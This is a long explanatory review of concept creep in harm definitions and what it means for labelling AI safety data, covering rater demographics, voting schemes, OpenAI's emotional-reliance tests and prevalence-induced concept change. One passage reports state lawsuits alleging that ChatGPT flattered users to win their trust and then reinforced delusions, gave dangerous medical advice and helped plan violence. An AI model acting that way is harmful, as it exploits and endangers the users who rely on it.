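There is only weak evidence that older people have narrower concepts of harm, as they might if the concepts have expanded since they grew up. Most of the correlations with age in the table are slightly negative, so younger people had somewhat broader concepts, but none is larger than 0.19. McGrath and Haslam and Pratt and colleagues both found a correlation of −0.10. It was statistically significant in Pratt and colleagues' sample of 956 but not in McGrath and Haslam's sample of 301, so the two studies probably agree on a small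 difference. In a doctoral dissertation, Sherwood (2025) found instead that the older group was more supportive of expanding harm concepts.

One survey cannot separate age from generation. Everyone who was 60 in a 2020 survey was born around 1960, because

birth year = survey year − age

and the survey year is the same for everybody. If the 60-year-olds have narrower concepts than the 25-year-olds, growing older may have narrowed them, or people born around 1960 may have had narrower concepts all along. Repeating the survey in 2030 would help, because researchers could then compare that generation at 60 and at 70. But any change might also come from events that affected everyone in between. McGrath and Haslam suggest that people may update their concepts throughout life as norms shift, which would explain why the age differences are so small. They also warn that a 65-year-old who does paid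 tasks online may not resemble other people of that age.

Most of the samples are American, Australian or recruited online, and several fit more than one of these descriptions. The main other group is the British participants in Harper and colleagues' work. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from these surveys about how people in India, Brazil or Nigeria use the same words. Better evidence on differences between countries comes from people who label data for AI systems.

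### Differences among the people who label safety data

Most labelling projects collect three to five ratings per conversation, too few to compare groups of raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations from raters in the United States and India. A separate group of 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. All the conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. *SimBench* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses the larger set, asks only whether the chatbot's last response seems unsafe for any reason, including violence, bias and misinformation, which leaves much to the rater's own concept of harm. In its example, the chatbot tells someone that they needn't talk to it if they don't want to.

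Each of the 350 conversations also had a label from an in-house safety expert, which other experts had checked. This label differed from the majority vote of the ordinary raters in 34% of conversations. In 30% only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4% only the majority vote was. This is partly because a third of all individual ratings were "unsafe", and a majority vote discards those ratings in any conversation where they make up less than half.

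Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied how people rate harm in computer-generated images. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities, and collected 20 to 30 or more ratings for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. They report the chance that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. The chance was 0.55 that a woman gave a higher score than a man, and 0.57 that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater. Between the youngest and oldest age bands it was 0.503, almost no difference.

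The wording of the question affected these gaps. When the researchers asked how harmful *other people* would find the image, the figure for women fell to 0.52 and the figure for Black raters to 0.53. A developer who wants labels that depend less on who the raters are could ask how other people would react, but would lose some of what raters know from their own lives.

Even when groups differ little on average, the choice of raters can change how some items are labelled. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary labelling by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everybody else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters as groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that the remaining raters passed. Raters with training in safety policy also missed many of the bias cases, so expert labels aren't always stricter. These figures probably overstate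 the disagreement in everyday data, because the researchers chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

Different rater characteristics matter for different material. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reanalyses a collection in which people scored toxicity from 0 to 4, and notes that the collection's creators had found the clearest effects for religious leaning, age and sexuality. Age was almost irrelevant for the images.

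The broadest comparison of countries is by Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. Among 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight datasets that gave both the demographics and the geographic background of their raters. They grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They then modelled each rating statistically using the item, the individual rater, and the rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Adding the cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets.

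The improvement was modest. On average, the zone accounted for about 5% of the differences between raters that remained after allowing for demographics. A developer therefore can't predict much about how an individual will label from their country alone, though country can matter more for certain items. Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries into four broad value groups and looked for items that only one group would probably judge unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this condition. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church, which all five raters from more traditional countries flagged and none of the eight from secular countries did.

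The 10% figure is rough because the researchers accepted groups with as few as three raters. Under their formula, two "unsafe" votes out of three give a 69% probability that most of the group would agree, which was enough for an item to count if the other groups were clearly on the "safe" side. When they required a probability above 70%, the share fell to about 3%. The evidence is also not all independent, since Lora Aroyo of Google is an author of this study and of the previous two collections, although several of the eight datasets come from other teams.

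Some judgements hardly vary between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the preferable action in everyday scenarios, and their choices were similar across nationality, age and gender. But most lived in the United States or Britain, and they weren't deciding what counts as harm.

### How a vote magnifies the choice of raters

Developers usually reduce several ratings to one label by majority vote. If each of three raters independently has a chance *p* of flagging an item, the chance that at least two flag it is

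3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

This comes to 0.35 when *p* = 0.4 and 0.65 when *p* = 0.6. A developer who replaced the first kind of rater with the second, but kept the same instructions, would get about 650 harmful labels per thousand such items instead of about 350. Replacing the raters one at a time raises the figure from 0.35 to 0.45, then 0.55, then 0.65.

The gap between a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of flagging an item is larger than most of the demographic differences above, though two individuals could easily differ that much. The vote also magnifies smaller gaps. Near the midpoint, a panel of three enlarges any difference by about half, so if raters each have a 0.48 or 0.52 chance of flagging an item, the panel has a 0.47 or 0.53 chance of labeling it harmful. Hiring more raters of the same kind widens the gap further. With 25 raters, the chance of a harmful label is 0.15 if each has a 0.4 chance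 of flagging the item and 0.85 if each has a 0.6 chance. Larger panels reduce random variation in the labels, but they also make the labels depend more on whom the developer recruited.

Who labels the data matters most for borderline items. The composition of the panel hardly matters for a request for help with a bombing if nearly everyone would flag it. In the surveys, people disagree about mild insults and ambiguous jokes, and concept creep would also show up in the labels for these items.

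### Ways to turn votes into labels

Suppose ten raters judge a joke about a religion, and five of them grew up in that religion. Four of those five flag the joke, and none of the other five do.

The joke is safe by majority vote. This method is cheap, and it produces the yes or no that simple refusal training needs. It also protects against careless work, which does occur. Aroyo and colleagues had to exclude 19 of their 123 American raters, some of whom had rushed or given every conversation the same label. But a majority vote treats the four flags here as if they were careless errors too, even though they follow an obvious pattern.

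Keeping the full distribution means recording that 40% of raters flagged the joke. A developer can then train a model to treat it differently from a joke that nobody flagged, and can set different thresholds for different harms, say 20% for encouragement of self-harm and 60% for rudeness. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, but if the harm standard changes later, the developer can move them without collecting new labels. The method needs more ratings per item because small samples vary widely. If 40% of a population would flag an item, a sample of five raters will often contain one flag or three.

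Separate labels by group would record 80% for one set of raters and zero for the other. This method shows most clearly that the disagreement follows group lines, which may be what a developer most needs to know about bias and religious insult. It's expensive, because five ratings from each of Rastogi and colleagues' 30 groups would mean 150 per item. Groups also represent individuals only roughly. Saakyan and colleagues warn that their four value groups combine quite different countries and that such data could reinforce stereotypes. The language models they tested were poor at predicting each group's verdict, so language models can't yet reliably replace human raters. A trained classifier had some success at picking out items on which the groups would split, which could help a developer decide where to spend money on human raters.

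With a defined panel, the developer decides in advance who should judge and writes it down. If one user in ten shares the religion, a panel of ten that mirrors the users would contain one such rater, and the joke would probably pass. If the developer thinks the people a joke targets should have more say, they get more seats. Neither choice is neutral, and choosing between them depends on which population the model should follow. A defined panel lets others see the choice and dispute it. It also makes labels from different years easier to compare, because the mix of raters can't change unnoticed, though individual raters' standards can still shift while they work.

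Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters by cultural background as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. When no better measure of cultural background is available, they suggest using the country where a rater was born or has lived longest. On the evidence so far, a sensible default is for developers to use a defined panel and keep each rater's vote, along with any background information the rater agrees to share. Developers can later calculate a majority label, a percentage or a breakdown by group from these records, but they can't recover the individual votes if they store only the majority label.

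## Telling a newly recognised harm from a stretched definition

Suppose a developer recruits the same kind of panel each year for three years, and the third panel flags messages that the first panel passed. Raters may have learned something about what such messages do to people, or they may have become stricter without learning anything. The labels would look the same either way, so the developer needs other evidence before changing the harm standard.

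McGrath and Haslam describe two popular explanations for the growing attention to harm. One, often associated with the political left, is that societies have started to notice mistreatment they used to ignore. The other, associated with the right, is that people have become oversensitive and fragile. The philosopher John Tasioulas calls the unwelcome kind of expansion "conceptual overreach". Schliesser (2023), in *On Public Reason & Inflated Concepts*, quotes his definition of an inflated concept as one that "absorbs ideas and demands that are foreign to it". This definition doesn't settle which expansions are overreach, because people disagree about what is foreign to "bullying" or "trauma".

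### Five possible causes

It helps to ask why a concept expanded, since each possible cause would leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| New phenomena | The concept expands soon after the new cases appear, and verdicts on older cases stay the same |
| Better evidence of injury | The concept expands after research on particular cases, and only to those cases |
| Rising sensitivity to harm | Many harm concepts expand together, including those with no new research behind them |
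| Falling rates of severe harm | The concept expands as its severe cases become rarer |
| Strategic use by advocates | The concept expands towards the conduct of the advocates' opponents |

New phenomena clearly explain some horizontal expansion, such as the extension of bullying to online behaviour, but they don't explain why some researchers stopped requiring bullying to be intentional.

Haslam's 2016 article gave the most weight to rising sensitivity to harm as an explanation for expanding concepts of harm, and linked that sensitivity to a liberal moral agenda. Haslam and colleagues later cited a study of books published between 1900 and 2007. Of the five kinds of moral language it tracked, only the language of harm rose steeply from about 1980. This is evidence that harm became more prominent, but not necessarily that people became more sensitive to it. A general rise in sensitivity should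 also have loosened psychiatric criteria across the board, but the review of successive DSM editions found no such pattern.

The history of prejudice research fits the prediction that concepts of harm widen as severe harm becomes rarer. As fewer Americans endorsed openly hostile statements about minorities, psychologists began to study subtler "modern" and "aversive" forms of racism. Laboratory experiments also show that people widen a category when clear examples of it become rare. But better evidence of injury could also explain this history, if the researchers had found real hostility that the older questionnaires missed.

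Haidt proposed a strategic explanation. In a passage from The Atlantic that appears in NYU Stern's *Professor Jonathan Haidt's research on "concept creep" is highlighted*, he predicted that left-leaning academics would use "motivated scholarship" to shift their concepts in ways that help to condemn conservatives. Two findings count against this as a full explanation. Harper and colleagues found that conservatives apply some concepts more broadly than liberals do. And if academics broadened a concept and the public then copied them, changes in psychology abstracts should come before changes in general text, but Haslam and colleagues report that such delayed relationships were very rare. Advocates outside universities could still stretch concepts for their own purposes.

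Haslam and colleagues do not list better evidence of injury among the causes of expansion, although it would be the clearest justification for expanding a concept of harm. People had always known that second-hand smoke was unpleasant, for example, but research linking it to disease gave them a reason to treat it as harmful.

### The dispute over Haslam's article

*Psychological Inquiry* published several commentaries alongside Haslam's article. Frank Furedi, a sociologist, traced the expansion to Western societies' growing preoccupation with risk and vulnerability. Brandt and Proulx (2016), in *Conceptual creep as a human (and scientific) goal*, presented expansion as a goal of people, including scientists. Haidt regarded concept creep as a rhetorical weapon.

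*Justice and the Moral Lexicon*, by the psychologists Niemi and Young (2016), defends expansion. It notes that Haslam cited Moynihan's 1993 essay but left out a reply published that year by the conservative columnist Charles Krauthammer. Krauthammer complained that Americans had begun to treat ordinary behaviour as deviant, and his examples included the growing attention to child abuse and date rape. Few people would now call that attention an overreach, so the feeling that a definition has gone too far is poor evidence that it has.

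Niemi and Young mainly argue that broader concepts of harm help people who are often not believed. Abuse, bullying and prejudice affect some groups more than others, and people in those groups are more likely to have their accounts dismissed. A broader concept gives them a recognised name for what happened. Niemi and Young also observe that Haslam appeals to harm when he defends narrower concepts. He worries about people who lose their jobs over minor friction at work, and about abused children whose suffering seems less serious once angry arguments between adults count as abuse too. Both sides are therefore weighing harms, and they disagree about whose to put first. A developer has to make a similar judgement, because a needless refusal also leaves the person who asked worse off.

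Haslam had warned of moral typecasting, in which people come to see others permanently as either victims or villains. Niemi and Young reply that recognising a harm need not have this effect. They cite restorative justice programmes, in which victims tell offenders how a crime affected them and offenders can express remorse. Studies have found that victims have fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress and offenders reoffend less. But these programmes deal with crimes, which even a narrow concept of harm would cover, so the studies provide little evidence about what happens when people treat a single thoughtless remark as abuse. Niemi and Young show that expanding a concept of harm can be right, but they don't offer a way to tell when the expansion has gone too far.

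### What broader concepts do to people

In *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) tested the worry that broadening a concept of harm trivialises it. They ran five studies with 1,819 American online participants, two on workplace bullying, two on trauma and one on sexual harassment. Participants read severe, typical examples of the concept, marginal examples, or a mixture. The researchers predicted that people who had read marginal examples would see the harm as less serious, and the results supported this prediction.

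A mixture of severe and mild cases is the closest to concept creep, because an expanding concept keeps its original cases. It is also the hardest to interpret. Suppose people rate severe bullying at 9 out of 10 for seriousness and mild bullying at 5. A category with equal numbers of each will average 7, so the word "bullying" will sound less serious even if everyone still rates the severe cases at 9. Severe bullying would be trivialised only if its own ratings dropped. A developer can avoid much of this problem by grading severity within each category, so that a report of 1,000 harassment cases also shows how many involved threats.

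Haslam and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and McNally led some people to adopt a broader concept of trauma. Those people were more likely to have lasting psychological effects after watching a disturbing video. This is direct evidence that broadening the concept can be harmful, since the researchers changed the concept themselves. But the experiment only tested reactions to one video, and a real bereavement or assault could affect people differently.

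The evidence of benefits comes largely from comparisons between people. Tse and Haslam found that people with broader concepts of mental disorder viewed seeking professional help more favourably. Asian American participants tended to have narrower concepts than White Americans, which partly explained why they viewed help-seeking less favourably. Chan and Haslam asked people to judge a case of workplace sexism. Those with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to think the woman had been harmed and deserved compensation. They also judged the man's behaviour as more deliberate and more deserving of punishment.

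These studies can't establish that broadening someone's concept would make them seek help or recognise mistreatment. People who already trust therapists, for instance, may both seek help readily and think of more conditions as disorders. Seeking help is also good only when the help is useful. Haslam and colleagues accept that readers could interpret the same result as better access to care or as overdiagnosis.

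Self-diagnosis could help or harm. Haslam's 2016 article drew on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that people who embrace a label can change how they see themselves and how they behave, which Haidt's summary calls a "looping effect". Someone who recognises their symptoms in a description of depression may finally see a doctor, but a person who decides that a bad week was a trauma may recover from it more slowly, if the result with the video holds more widely. A chatbot trained on a broad harm standard could contribute to this by suggesting the word "trauma" to users who had not thought of it.

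The direct evidence for the drawbacks of broader definitions is somewhat stronger than the evidence for their benefits, but it covers only a few concepts. It is not enough reason for a developer to favour narrow definitions in general, particularly when the group at risk has struggled to get anyone to take its complaints seriously.

### Has "safety" expanded too?

Concept creep may also have affected the field that trains harmless models. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has expanded both horizontally and vertically in discussions of AI. Their baseline is safety science, the engineering discipline that deals with aircraft, power stations and similar systems. There, safety usually means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health has mainly meant bodily injury and severe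 psychological injury such as trauma.

Fearnley and Habli give three reasons for this choice. AI safety research has inherited many of its methods from safety science. Industrial standards, such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems, already use the definition. Engineers also broadly agree on what it means, so it is easier to measure change against it.

Fearnley and Habli give systemic injustice and existential risk as examples of horizontal expansion. Systemic injustice includes hiring software that disadvantages people by race or gender, and propaganda that weakens democratic institutions. Existential risk includes a superintelligent system that escapes human control. Their examples of vertical expansion are a chatbot whose manipulative conversation makes a user anxious or depressed, and social media feeds that encourage addictive use. They attribute the expansion largely to the technology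 itself, which adapts to its users and operates in many parts of society at once. They also point to concern for vulnerable users, who can be significantly affected by something most people would find mild.

They see benefits in the broader concept. Developers who use it have to consider how people and institutions interact with a system, as well as the quality of its data and code. The broader concept could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safety" can mean many things, the author of a safety case has to specify which harms it covers and for whom.

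Broadening the meaning of "safety" causes factional disputes over what belongs in the field and risks leaving the word without a definite meaning. Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs too. Fearnley and Habli also cite a warning about "safetywashing", in which developers present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. They decline to judge whether the expansion is good overall.

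Safety engineering is a questionable baseline for this argument. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing two contexts, safety in general and safety in AI, as well as two periods. If AI researchers used the word broadly from the start, their concept differs from the engineers' but hasn't expanded. Someone who entered the field because they were worried about superintelligence would treat existential risk as the original meaning and biased hiring as the addition. Human extinction also looks like harm to human health on the largest scale. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. Those losses are new to the engineers' definition, but it always covered the deaths.

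The vertical claim has a similar weakness. Engineers define risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, so a milder harm can be a large risk if it is common. Suppose a serious injury counts for 100 points and a spell of distress for 1. A machine that seriously injures one of its million users causes 100 points of harm, while a chatbot that distresses 1% of a million users causes 10,000. Concern about distress could therefore grow because chatbots reach so many people, even if the threshold for harm stayed the same. But this explanation works only if distress already counted as harm, which it didn't under the narrowest reading of the engineers' definition.

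Fearnley and Habli support their account with statements from governments, institutes and researchers. These are evidence that prominent people now use "safety" broadly, but not of how common that use is or when it began. Still, the paper illustrates how any judgement about creep depends on the starting point. For someone who maintains a harm standard, the most useful starting point is the previous version of that standard, because the existing labels and tests reflect it.

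### Four questions about a changed standard

To use this baseline, the developer asks four questions about a case that counts as harmful under the new standard but not under the old one.

1. Is the phenomenon new? If the authors of the old standard could not have considered the case, the new standard fills a gap. Realistic fake videos of private individuals are an example. A new phenomenon can still be harmless, so the next question applies here too.
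2. Is there causal evidence of injury? The best evidence compares people who experienced the thing with similar people who didn't. If it shows an injury that the old standard would already have taken seriously, the developer has found a newly recognised harm, even if the phenomenon itself is old.
3. Has only the threshold fallen? The developer can apply both versions of the standard to the same series of cases, running from mild to severe, much as the studies in the DSM review diagnosed the same people under successive editions. If the line has moved while knowledge of the effects has stayed the same, someone has made a value judgement. It may be a good one, but the developer should defend it as a value judgement and not as a discovery.
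4. Has only the label changed? Haslam and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly use "mental health" for what they once called "well-being", so that low well-being risks looking like an illness. If a user's remark about feeling flat now falls under the rules for mental illness, the model's answer may change even though the remark and the evidence have not. The developer should then keep the old treatment under the new name.

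The developer should ask these questions about each case separately, because a single word can cover cases with different answers. "Bullying" expanded to include online threats, which were new, as well as one-off slights, which already existed. Sometimes nobody will yet know the answer to the question about injury, and the developer should record that too.

A developer can't tell from these questions whether the threshold for harm fell because people became more sensitive to it, because it became rarer, or because someone stood to gain from a broader definition. Usually the developer doesn't need to know, since an advocate who stands to gain may still be right about the injury.

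### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Emotional reliance on AI is a useful test case because OpenAI added it to its safety tests on a known date. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, announced that emotional reliance would join the standard tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI then included it when testing GPT-5.1. The company had already used the idea in *Helping people when they need it most*, which stated that GPT-5, launched in August 2025, had improved at "avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

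OpenAI's definition separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns of use, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment.

Small measurement errors can change that estimate a lot, as OpenAI acknowledges for all such rare events. Suppose 500 users in a million are over-attached, and the detection software finds all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag about 1,500 people, three times the true number.

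Dependence on chatbots is partly new. People have long become dependent on partners, gambling and games, and researchers measure dependence on chatbots with scales derived from earlier work on people and devices. But a chatbot answers each user individually, at any hour, and its maker can change its personality for everyone at once. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, found that changes in a companion's behaviour could upset users who had grown used to its attention and affection, a kind of distress that an older standard would not have covered.

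The evidence of injury is weaker than the prominence of the issue suggests. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment among these studies, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting point.

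But the participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose friendship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also used the chatbot more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions that the team registered in advance, which concern the voice and the type of conversation. The researchers did control those. With time spent held constant, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who used text. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones did. These results don't match the simple fear that warm, intimate chatbots create dependence.

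People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for those using text. If the voice encouraged longer use and longer use increased dependence, holding time constant would hide part of the voice's effect. Fang and colleagues also had no group that went without a chatbot, so they can't say whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people more or less lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included such a group, randomly assigning people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to do a task without AI.

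*From Reliance to Overreliance*, the 2026 study of companion users, also does not establish the direction of causation. It recorded 25 instances in which emotional dependence occurred together with harm in the user's relationship with the chatbot. One participant felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That participant's isolation may have come before the reliance, and the chatbot could have made it worse, made it more bearable or made no difference.

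OpenAI's threshold for harm has clearly fallen in one sense. Its routine tests used to cover suicide and self-harm, and now also cover attachment to a chatbot, which is usually milder. How far the threshold has fallen is harder to say, because the definition and the published example differ. The definition describes attachment that damages a person's life, but in the example a user only says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the model responds by encouraging human contact. Many shy people could say that without neglecting anyone. The clinicians who judged the model's answers on mental health, suicide and reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so experts have no settled view on which to base the threshold.

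The label changed, and OpenAI also retrained the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers on the new reliance test rose from 50.7% in the August version to 97.6% in October. The test uses difficult cases that earlier models handled badly, and another language model grades the answers against OpenAI's policy. The score therefore measures how well the model follows the policy. It doesn't measure whether any user became less dependent or better off.

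Lawsuits have since applied the label to much more serious events. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) reports that the states also allege ChatGPT fosters dangerous emotional dependencies. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

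These are allegations, and they don't isolate the effect of reliance. If a chatbot coached a dependent user towards suicide, the coaching would already have counted as harm under the old standard. Reliance might have made the user more likely to follow the advice, which would be a good reason to watch for it, but this wouldn't show that attachment is itself an injury. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states are also suing under consumer protection laws. A court could find that OpenAI misled customers about safety without deciding whether attachment harms them.

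Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, which doesn't fit the idea that harm concepts expand only to serve the left. Strategy may still play a part, because a phrase that links a common habit to the worst outcomes helps a plaintiff.

On this evidence, severe emotional reliance on a chatbot is a plausible new harm, while counting ordinary fondness for one as harm mostly reflects a lowered threshold. A developer has good reason to keep severe reliance in its safety tests while research continues. This precaution has little downside when the model can go on helping and encourage the user to stay in touch with other people. The case for correcting someone who only says they enjoy the conversation is much weaker. The developer should label the two kinds of case separately, note that the evidence of injury is provisional, and write down which result would change its view, such as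 a long trial in which heavy users who cut back became no less lonely than those who carried on.

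## Keeping labellers' standards constant as harmful examples become rare

Safety training makes a model's worst outputs rarer, so the people who label its later outputs see mostly mild ones. They could then start to count milder outputs as harmful without deciding to lower their threshold. This would be an example of what psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change, the tendency to widen a category when clear examples of it become rare.

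### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical research

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) named this effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In their first experiment, 21 Harvard students each judged 1,000 dots, whose colours ranged from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared on its own for half a second, and the student pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps, reaching 6% from dot 351 onwards. By the last 200 dots, students in the second group were calling some in-between shades blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments of the same shades had not changed.

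Two later experiments used judgements closer to harm. In one, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. As clearly threatening faces became rare, the students judged more of the milder ones to be threats. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had classed the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical using ratings from several hundred Americans. In one ambiguous proposal, participants would receive a plant that causes itching and be told that it relieves itching. As unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

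The researchers also tried to prevent the shift, but it appeared every time. They told some students that blue dots would definitely become less common. They asked others to give the same answer whenever they saw a dot again, and offered some of these a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent people in the study.

| Task and condition | Participants | Judgements each | Share of clear examples | Estimated shift (95% confidence interval) |
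|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots, told the share might vary | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | 12.50 (8.85 to 16.09) |
| Dots, told the share would fall | 39 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | 21.74 (17.83 to 25.77) |
| Dots, no request for consistency | 91 in four groups | 800 | 50% to 6% | 21.98 (18.44 to 25.49) |
| Dots, asked to be consistent | Same experiment | 800 | 50% to 6% | 27.84 (23.72 to 31.88) |
| Dots, asked and offered a bonus | Same experiment | 800 | 50% to 6% | 15.34 (12.13 to 18.38) |
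| Dots, gradual fall | 37 in three groups | 800 | 50% to 6% | 15.92 (11.63 to 20.36) |
| Dots, sudden fall | Same experiment | 800 | 50% to 6% | 15.26 (11.04 to 19.45) |
| Dots, rising share | 22 | 1,000 | 6% to 50% | −8.13 (−12.31 to −4.05) |
| Threatening faces | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% | 4.84 (3.12 to 6.53) |
| Research proposals | 84 | 240 | 33% to 4% | 5.10 (3.09 to 7.10) |

The estimates compare how judgements changed over time in the group that saw a changing mix of items and the group that saw a constant mix. Zero would mean no difference between the groups. The negative figure means that the concept of blue narrowed when blue dots became more common. The estimates come from a statistical model of the odds of each answer, so they don't convert into a percentage of reclassified items, and figures for different tasks aren't comparable.

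In the experiment on consistency, the estimated shift was about 30% lower in the group offered a bonus for consistency than in the group that received no request. It was higher in the group asked to be consistent without a bonus. But the experiment divided only 91 people among four groups, too few to conclude that asking for consistency backfires. The bonus was also small and uncertain, and a rater whose job depends on consistency might resist the shift better.

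### How far the effect generalises

A 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports two experiments that reproduced the shift in colour judgements. It also reports that the mix of colours affected how similar the colours seemed to people who weren't asked to categorise them, so the shift may involve more than how people use a word.

The experiment closest to Haslam's subject is in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 138 students in Germany whether each of 240 short statements described a mental illness. The clear cases included a person who can't tell whether things are real or happening in their mind, and the ambiguous ones included a person with few social contacts who tends to withdraw. When clear cases fell from a third of the statements to 4%,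 students counted more statements as illness. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). The researchers calculated that an identical study would have about a one in three chance of missing an effect of that size.

Age also seems to matter. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues found that older adults' judgements of both colours and ethics shifted less than younger adults'. In their computational model, part of the difference comes from older people's tendency to repeat their previous answers. Someone can repeat an answer without applying a standard, so this would be a poor reason to recruit older raters.

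Studies of body image have given mixed results. In a 2022 experiment with 419 young women, the share of thin bodies in a series of pictures rose from 50% to 94%, and participants became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology studies, ran the experiment again in 2024 with 201 women. The estimated effect was 0.53, compared with 3.85 in the original, and was not statistically significant. But the design placed the boundary between "thin" and "overweight" at a body mass index of about 20, while the most ambiguous pictures were between about 23 and 32. Women who saw mostly thin bodies therefore saw very few ambiguous ones, so Clearer Thinking does not regard its result as strong evidence against the effect.

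In a related study, changing the share of muscular bodies shifted young men's judgements, but changing the share of thin bodies did not. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, take such differences as a sign that the effect depends on social context, including stereotypes people have already learned. If they are right, raters' standards might drift for one kind of harm but not another.

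### Feedback can reverse the shift

In the original experiments, nobody told participants whether their answers were right. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) analysed the judgements of 51 people who worked both with and without such feedback. The researchers treated the middle of the colour range as the true boundary and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People widened their concept of blue when they had no feedback, but narrowed it when they received feedback after each answer.

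Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more often. Because few blue dots remain to miss, people with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms, and they become more cautious about answering "yes".

Researchers who study airport security and medical screening have long worried about this caution because it leads people to overlook rare weapons and tumours. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The shift was larger when they received feedback after every answer. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies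 tended to report bigger shifts, but the direction was consistent.

Concepts widen much less in the studies that most resemble professional labelling. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used a phone app on which people label medical images, sometimes for cash prizes. The 803 participants judged whether pictures showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Without feedback, they were only slightly more willing to report cancer when 20% of the images showed it than when 50% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, likewise found no significant shift without feedback among either novices or professionals identifying abnormal blood cells.

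These two studies made the target less rare than Levari and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference. The task may also matter. Reviewing earlier work, Lyu and colleagues observe that categories widen most reliably when they have no clear standard of correctness, as with "blue", though nobody has tested this systematically. Borderline safety labels may be more like judgements of dot colour than of skin lesions or blood cells, because no test can settle whether a sarcastic reply is harassment in the way that biopsies and expert panels can settle what a lesion or cell is.

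### What falling severity could do to safety labels

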